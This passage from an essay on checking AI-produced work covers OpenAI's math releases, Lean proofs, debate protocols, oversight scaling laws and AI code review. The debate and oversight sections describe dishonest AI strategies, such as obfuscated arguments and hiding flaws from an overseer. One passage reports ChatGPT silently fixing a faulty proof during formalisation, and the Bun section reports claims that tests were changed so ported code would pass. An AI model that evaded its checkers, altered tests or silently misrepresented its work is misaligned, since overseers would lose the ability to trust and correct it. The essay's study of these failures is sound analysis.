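OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's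 statement that it found them in an internal audit.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if the Lean kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it is weak evidence because a single error led to all three withdrawals. If 58% of the results lacked Lean proofs, an error in a randomly chosen result would have a 58% chance of falling in that group.

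The definite verdicts so far are mostly these rejections and repairs, while the favourable ones are forecasts and first impressions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. Others wrote their reactions within days for Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of them, Roman Sauer, was stunned to find a trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems, though recognising a method doesn't establish that the argument using it is correct.

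Poor writing slows checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

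Even the formalised results needed a human check. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match should take far less time than reading the proofs, but it takes someone who knows both Lean and the field.

Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles in the worst case. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper claims, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. The review had not reached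 a verdict by November 7, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

### A certified theorem beside an uncertified paper

A sound Lean proof does not guarantee that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the original proof was still wrong.

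Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One inequality in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. For another inequality, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong and accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

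The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an inequality from the paper has no certificate for it, so she must check it herself or work from the Lean code.

A proof checker also can't check whether an idea is new. In August, OpenAI released ten results that all had Lean certificates. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

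### Questions the worker can't prepare for

In the methods so far, the worker hands over a complete proof. In an interactive proof, the checker instead asks the worker a series of questions, chosen partly at random so that a cheating worker can't prepare false answers in advance.

Suppose a server claims that the values of a formula g, summed over every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs, come to S. There are 1,048,576 combinations, and the client doesn't want to add them up. The sumcheck protocol, a standard method from the early 1990s, lets her check the total in 20 rounds, provided that g is a polynomial of low degree:

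1. The server sends a polynomial g₁(X), which it claims is the sum with the first input left open as X.
2. The client checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S.
3. She picks a random number r₁ and asks the server to justify the value g₁(r₁), which is a sum over the other 19 inputs.
4. They repeat this until no inputs are left open. The client then calculates g(r₁, …, r₂₀) herself and compares it with the server's last claim.

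If S is wrong, the server has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so a random r₁ almost certainly leaves the server with another false claim to defend. The last one is a value the client can calculate. If she draws her random numbers from a range of about 2 × 10¹⁸, a false total escapes with a probability below one in 10¹⁶. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.)

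Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, used this method to check whole computations. They describe a computation as a circuit, which is a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The server makes a claim about the output, and the protocol reduces it to a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the client already has. For an input of length n and a circuit with d layers, her work is about

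n · poly(d, log n)

where "poly" stands for some polynomial. If the number of layers is small, this is little more than the time she needs to read the input. The server's work stays polynomial in n, so an ordinary computer can do it, and no amount of computing power lets a dishonest server cheat except by luck.

The client saves less work as d, the number of layers, grows. A computation that many machines could carry out side by side has few layers, however large it is. If each step needs the result of the one before, d grows with the length of the task. METR's long tasks resemble the second kind, because each fix reveals the next problem. Later cryptographic methods can check long chains of steps too, but they assume that the server can't break the cryptography.

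The client must also know exactly which computation she wants, which is the harder condition to meet in ordinary work. An interactive proof could show that a server ran a particular tax program correctly on a client's records, but not that the program gives good advice. No circuit exists for advising a client well.

### Two systems that check each other

Debate is meant to keep checking easy without requiring an exact specification. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The developers train both systems to win. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

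Suppose one system says that a company's million expense claims add up to $48 million, and the other says that this is wrong. The judge can settle it without adding up the claims:

1. The first system has to state subtotals for the first and second half of the claims, which must add up to $48 million.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. The second system points to it.
3. The first system splits that half in the same way, and they continue.
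4. After 20 rounds, a single expense claim is left, and the judge compares it with the receipt.

The judge reads one receipt instead of a million because each round focuses on the weakest part of the other side's case. If the second system challenges a correct total, every subtotal is also correct, so it loses when the judge checks the receipt.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge who can do only a moderate (polynomial) amount of work can settle problems in NP, such as a sudoku, if a single system presents evidence. With two debaters who both play perfectly, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who wins from a position in a complicated board game. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

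Perfect play is a strong assumption because, for some problems in PSPACE, the honest debater would need an infeasible amount of computation to find the right moves.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a dishonest strategy called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the mistake, despite knowing there must be one.

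For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly tell that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither contains one. One of these claims is false, but the opponent doesn't know which, so she has to guess. The debater then splits the range she challenges in the same way. She would need to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach the factor, and her chance of guessing right in even the first 20 rounds is about one in a million. In this case she could run the quick test in front of the judge instead. Many real arguments, such as whether a company should enter a market, have no such shortcut.

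*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) tries to limit how much work an honest debater must do. It considers step-by-step tasks in which some steps require human judgment. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the number of steps, even if the dishonest debater does vastly more. In the simplest version, the judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. When human judgments vary at random, the number of questions depends on how much any single judgment can affect the result.

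This works only if such a procedure exists and the honest debater can carry it out. A literature review with stated rules for including papers might qualify, but an insight that a model can't break into steps would not.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a form of debate that doesn't require locating the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover may then dispute one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't tell which estimates are wrong, so it can't pick one to dispute to its advantage.

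This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%. No estimator could reliably tell those two cases apart, so debaters would need a different argument for the same conclusion that holds even if a few steps are weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that such an argument exists.

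### Experiments with debate

Early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave readers arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counterarguments. Readers answered about as accurately without any of these arguments.

Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read, except for the extracts the debaters quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Debate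 raised human judges' accuracy from 60%, when they saw only the question, to 88%, and weaker AI models' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

The judges in these experiments lacked information rather than ability, since they could have answered the questions by reading the story. Software confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the story, so much of the checking was mechanical. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the systems had to defend answers assigned to them. But on tasks where the judge already had all the information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the weak model answer alone.

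Debate seems to help even when people have strong prior opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. The gain was smaller for people who started out sceptical of mainstream views.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight gets worse as the worker becomes more capable than the overseer. They treat it as a game between the two and rate each side with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

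P = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − O) / 400))

where W is the worker's score at evading oversight and O is the overseer's score at catching it. A gap of 400 points against the overseer leaves it about a 9% chance. These scores are specific to the game, and rise with a model's general ability at a rate that Engels and colleagues measured for each game.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. When the total gap in general ability is 400 points, they estimate that the method succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall for larger gaps.

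A simplified example shows when the extra steps help. Suppose checking is 300 points easier than evading. An overseer 400 points weaker than the worker then performs as if it were only 100 points behind, and succeeds 36% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed drops to 33%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If checking had no advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Nested oversight can therefore build on an advantage that checking already has, but it makes success less likely where there is none.

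The estimates come from games with clear winners and models far weaker than today's. The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the exact rates. The code result is the least encouraging for buyers of long software tasks, because the overseer had to find a flaw that the worker tried to hide.

### Who writes the statement

Lean checks a proof against a theorem, and an interactive proof checks an output against a program and its input. Debate is more flexible because the question can be in plain English, but the judge still has to decide what counts as a good answer.

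If Anna, the condo seller in Surge AI's test, asked only whether both of her closing dates met the residence requirement, all three methods could confirm that they did, and she would never hear about the August 2027 deadline. A debate over what she should know before choosing a date would do better, since a debater could win by pointing out the omission. But Anna would have to think to ask the broader question, and the judge would have to see why a failed sale matters to someone in her position.

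Even in mathematics, where statements are among the most exact of any field, they can fall short of what people want. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that when AI companies use open problems to test new models, solving them could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. They valued famous open problems partly for the ideas that people would need to solve them, and a Lean certificate confirms only the solution.

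## AI reviewers in use

Lean can certify a theorem because someone has stated it exactly, but few pull requests come with an exact statement of what the change must do. Many software teams therefore use AI reviewers, which read a change and comment on it as a colleague would. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI systems were reviewing 84% of all pull requests by April 2026. These reviewers keep verification cheap only if they catch enough faults to justify their price without raising many false alarms, and if the buyer can afford to measure how well they work.

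### What a review costs

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its paid reviewer, lists an average price of $15 to $25 per review, with larger changes costing more. Several agents read the change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault, and a further step tests their findings against the code's behaviour to remove false alarms. A review averages about 20 minutes. A team can also have every update to a pull request reviewed, so a change revised three times could need four reviews, costing $60 to $100 in total.

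The company with the doubling target spent about $19 per pull request on Claude Code in April, so one review at Anthropic's price would cost about as much as writing the change. For a developer with 44 pull requests a month, reviewing each once would cost $660 to $1,100, compared with $856 for writing them. The comparison is rough because most of the company's pull requests are small and should cost less than average to review.

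Other sellers charge less or bill differently. CodeAnt AI offers unlimited reviews for $24 per user per month, or about 55 cents per pull request for the same developer. At that price, a seller probably can't afford as much computing per review. GitHub (2026) announced that from June 1 it would bill each Copilot review for AI usage and, on private projects, for server time as well. *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026), a page by the competing seller Codacy, reports that three of the five vendors it compares changed how they bill between April and June. One of them, Cursor, is moving its reviewer from $40 seats to usage pricing, under which the total bill rises with the amount of code.

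*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review adds to cost and quality in a controlled experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned a final program instead of comments.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Cost of writing | Added cost of review |
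|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | $0.19 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | $0.19 | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | $0.23 | $0.16 |

Review cost between about two-thirds and four-thirds as much as writing. It helped when the draft was weak, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and repaired only 3 of its faulty ones. A buyer with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the program and skip the review. That cost about half as much as having Claude correct GPT-5.5's drafts and gave slightly better results. A reviewer that only comments, as Anthropic's does, would do less damage because a person can ignore its bad suggestions, but that person has to spend time identifying them.

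### Faults caught and false alarms

The price of a review doesn't include the time people spend sorting through its findings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many false alarms an AI auditor raises at each level of detection. A small Claude model wrote short Python programs, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model had been shown but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. An AI auditor from a different company then read each program without seeing the hidden tests.

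The auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. After eight separate readings, it had caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. Dong also pooled readings from three families of models and ran a similar study on scientific code. The table's last column assumes that one program in ten is faulty.

| What the auditors read | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flagged programs that are faulty, if 10% are faulty |
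|---|---|---|---|
| General code, one model, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| General code, three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| Scientific code, given the whole problem, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| Scientific code, given only the relevant step, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |

The flags help only a little, since 10% of programs picked at random would have a fault. For 1,000 programs in the first row, people would have to check 174 flagged programs to find 30 faults. At ten minutes per program and $100 an hour, that takes 29 hours and costs about $97 per fault found. The other 70 faults go unnoticed.

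These faults had already survived one set of tests, so they were harder to find than average. Some may have been impossible to find from the description alone. Of the 110 faulty programs, 57 were never flagged by any of three families of models, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of those the description didn't settle what the program should do. A better reviewer wouldn't help much with those 44, because the description is incomplete.

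Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the share of faults it caught by 31 percentage points. It also raised the share of correct programs it flagged by 21 percentage points. A seller can therefore advertise a high detection rate by accepting more false alarms, or a low false-alarm rate by missing more faults.

Anthropic's March launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, is much more favourable. The share of the company's own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the AI reviewer found that a one-line change would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

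Anthropic's system checks its own findings before posting them, so it may well raise fewer false alarms than Dong's auditor. But the 1% figure excludes wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking. Anthropic also doesn't report what share of all faults its reviewer finds. Engineers' ratings aren't enough to measure that share, because it also depends on the faults that nobody found.

### Why merge rates say little about review quality

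In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev collection that had received review comments. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The comparison leaves out pull requests that a reviewer had formally approved, dismissed or sent back for changes, because AI reviewers working alone never did any of these.

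Timing explains part of the gap, because 20% of pull requests in the AI-only group were still open, twice the share in the other group. Among pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed, the merge rate was 56% in the AI-only group and 76% in the other.

A low merge rate doesn't show that the review was poor. Maintainers tend to comment on changes they care about, so a pull request with only AI comments may be one nobody wanted. As with Duma and colleagues' figures, the AI-only group may also include changes that a person read without commenting.

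A good reviewer can lower the merge rate. Suppose 40 of 100 changes are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything produces a merge rate of 100%. One who catches every fault produces the same rate if the authors fix the faults, but 60% if they abandon the faulty changes. The rate depends more on what authors and maintainers do after the review than on how many faults the reviewer found.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for much of the gap. They searched the comments on the 98 abandoned AI-only pull requests for words linked to serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. On 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words. They didn't run the same test on the merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. They cite stronger evidence on how people respond, from a large analysis in which developers acted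 on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool.

### What happened to maintainers' workload

Even a useful reviewer may not save people time, because contributors can respond by submitting more work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied popular Python projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it at different times with 1,902 who didn't use it during the two years of data. For each month, they measured how much the adopters' activity had changed since before adoption and subtracted the change among maintainers who hadn't adopted it yet. This removes trends that affected everyone, such as the growth in AI-written code.

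After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from bots, automated accounts that in this study mostly make routine updates, kept rising. People's pull requests also added about 14% fewer lines.

People's code changes were merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, a person's change was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot's change was about 21% less likely. The speed advantage shrank as changes got larger, so on this evidence AI review helps least with the long pieces of work that take people the most effort to check.

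Xu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers add to the maintenance burden. But they didn't measure the hours people spent, and a maintainer who handles 10% more pull requests with Copilot's help may be working less than before. It is also unclear from their definition of comments whether Copilot's own comments are counted. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and may have done so because they expected more work. In one robustness check, an estimate is marked as highly significant although its stated standard error is larger than the estimate. The study gives stronger evidence that AI review didn't reduce the amount of incoming work than that it made maintainers' jobs harder.

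### Checkers that miss the same faults

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a buyer can add another. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that each one misses it. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the result is 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. A buyer who assumes independence would expect the second checker to remove nine-tenths of the remaining faults, but it removes fewer than half.

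In the earlier example of an 8-hour task, the agent fails one time in five. If an uncaught failure costs $50,000, a single checker leaves an average loss of $1,000 per task. Adding a second checker is worth up to $900 per task if its misses are independent of the first one's, and up to $450 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

When the same model reads the same work repeatedly, it can find far fewer faults than independent readings would. In Dong's results, eight readings found 30% of the faults, but they would have found 60% if each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of finding a given fault.

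Having a different model check the work helps, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the rates were 42% and 13%. After accounting for accuracy and other traits, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so buying the checker from a different company removes little of the overlap. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

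*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. Models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who knew the law could have picked out the right answer almost every time. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

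*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting errors aren't the same as missed faults in code. But if two checkers each missed 10% of faults, and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, the models' average, both would miss about 8%.

Models also tend to overrate work that resembles their own. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, which is a problem for buyers who hope to use a cheap model to check an expensive one.

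The evidence on code review is more encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude.

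Adding a checker that works differently from an AI reviewer can help more than adding a second model. Dong deliberately damaged 140 data items, then checked them with an AI auditor and with an ordinary program written from the data's documentation. The program flagged 92 and the auditor flagged 65. 28 items got past both, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses works out to about 0.07.

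Dong also used a program to compare reported results with the files and logs behind them. It caught all 49 cases in which the results disagreed with the records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in both. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The program costs almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to use it before paying for an AI review.

### Checking the checker by sampling

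Because AI reviewers differ so much, a buyer needs to know how often faults get past the one she uses. She can have people carefully examine a random sample of the work it approved. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no failures in n samples would be

0.999ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no failures falls below 5% at about 3,000 samples. So 3,000 clean samples give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the failure rate the buyer wants to rule out, so 300 clean samples are enough for 1 in 100.

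The number of tasks to check doesn't depend on how many the AI system does. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to approve a million refunds a year, and a clerk can check one in two minutes. Checking 3,000 takes 100 hours, or $10,000 at the $100 an hour used earlier, which adds one cent to each refund. If the retailer issued only 10,000 refunds, the same test would add a dollar to each. If each refund were $40, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would lose the retailer $400, far less than the test would cost. Sampling therefore comes closest to keeping the cost of verification flat, but only for frequent, similar tasks.

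The test can also reject a system that meets the standard. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 samples without a failure. After one failure, the buyer needs about 4,700 samples in total, with no second failure, to reach the same conclusion. If the people checking the samples notice only half of the failures, the buyer needs about 6,000 samples with no detected failures.

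The number of engineers needed to check a sample of code depends on how long a careful reading takes. The company with the doubling target merges tens of thousands of pull requests a month, so it has enough to sample from. At half an hour each, 3,000 reviews would occupy about nine engineers for a month.

Sampling doesn't work for rare, large tasks. A firm that commissions one market-entry strategy a year would need 3,000 years to collect a sample of 3,000. A firm can also know that its failure rate is low without knowing which tasks fail. If the retailer's agent also approved a single $2 million contract among 10,000 refunds, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 70% chance of missing it. The retailer should have someone check the contract and use sampling only for the refunds.

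Catalini and colleagues expect companies to ration checks in roughly this way. But to choose which work to check fully, a company has to know in advance where large losses could occur, which is hard because a one-line change that breaks a login system looks like thousands of harmless ones.

### False confidence and tired people

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their model, automated checks get cheaper as computing power grows, so firms count more of their work as verified. If the checker has the same blind spots as the worker, faults get through, and the recorded share of verified work can look stable while the work drifts away from what people want. They assume that shared blind spots greatly increase this drift, but they do not measure the effect.

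Studies of correlated errors support the assumption that blind spots overlap, but they don't establish how much harm this causes. By Dong's figures, if 10% of programs are faulty and the auditor flags nothing in eight readings of a program, the chance that it is faulty falls only to 8.5%. A manager who treats such a program as verified has learned almost nothing about it. A better reviewer would lower the figure further, but a buyer can't tell by how much without knowing how many faults the reviewer misses.

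However, people may be worse reviewers than AI. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and only the testers did worse in longer sessions. Spotting one dangerous command is a much narrower task than judging whether a change does what a company needs. Still, an AI reviewer should be compared with the review people would actually have given the work, and overloaded reviewers often give it very little attention.

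The effect of an AI reviewer therefore depends on what it replaces. If many of the uncommented approvals at the company with the doubling target followed only a glance, an AI reviewer that catches 30% of faults would be an improvement there. But people also commented on a smaller share of pull requests as AI review spread. If the company counts both human and AI review as verification, its figures will have improved whether or not its AI reviewers catch the faults that people used to find.

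## Will delegation stay with tasks that are cheap to check?

There is reason to expect companies to delegate mostly work that is cheap to check, and they would then seldom have to rely on an AI reviewer of unknown accuracy. Developers can train AI most effectively on work that a computer can score, so AI should become good at checkable work first. Buyers would rather delegate when they can confirm the result, and sellers can attract them by charging only for confirmed results. If all of this holds, people will keep doing the work that is expensive to check.

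### Practice needs a score

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that computers in the 1980s automated work that somebody could specify as exact rules, such as bookkeeping, while AI automates work that a computer can verify, because a model can practise it. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI has improved quickly at maths and coding and more slowly at strategic and creative work. Where no automatic reward exists, a model has to generalise from its other training or learn by weaker methods such as imitation.

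Wei calls the same idea verifier's law. He says the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, where a computer can measure any proposed answer immediately. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) makes a similar prediction about measurable tasks with a feedback loop.

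Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he says a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. So most well-known benchmarks would be easy to verify even if AI were improving just as fast at other work. METR's finding that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole is better evidence for the law, though it doesn't show that the relationship is proportional.

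### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run.

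In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, which comes to about $600,000 at $100 an hour. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, so Sumner isn't a neutral source.

Nobody could have read all the new code in that time. At 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 2,000 hours to read the million lines that the port added, and this would have cost more than writing them. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million assertions (statements of what Bun should do in a particular case). The tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, so he could run them on both versions.

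The old code also served as a detailed specification. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults. One reviewer found code that released memory while a library was still using it, which Rust's own checks had missed. Sumner also read a lot of the new code next to the original, and he merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. So although the project would have taken three engineers a year, its checks were short enough to run thousands of times.

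Sumner counts 19 known regressions that the tests missed, meaning things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of assertion runs the code inside it in every Zig build, but Rust leaves the equivalent out of release builds. This removed a step that Bun's development server needed, although debug builds still worked. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

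In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough for a million lines of new code. Kelley and Sumner are in a bitter dispute, but Sumner's own figures support Kelley on this point. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that the tests had not kept out of the last Zig version. Passing the tests is still better evidence for a port than for a new program, because a port only has to match what the old program did. Kelley also calls the new lines unreviewed, whereas Sumner says two AI reviewers read each one.

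Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics say the developers changed some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says they didn't skip or delete any, but that doesn't rule out changes. Some changes may have been harmless. For example, one test required Bun to reject a very deeply nested file, but the Rust version needed less memory and could read it.

The tests also couldn't show whether the port achieved its purpose. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust doesn't guarantee correct use of memory. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more typical Rust style.

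Claude Code began running on the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Bun released its first stable Rust version on August 20, 98 days after Sumner merged the port. Between the merge and the release, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and tested parts of the program continuously with generated inputs. The team also added features, so only some of the 98 days went into checking.

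Later changes to Bun have no old program to be checked against. Shortly before the release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reported over 5,000 open pull requests and said that bots had made most of the past month's commits. Some of these pull requests may be duplicates or abandoned, but people or AI reviewers still have to sort through them.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating Bun's port to Rust would take an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a large budget for AI. Checking the port in May took little effort largely because Bun's developers had already spent years writing the tests. The port is good evidence that people will give large jobs to AI when such a check exists.

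### Paying for resolved requests

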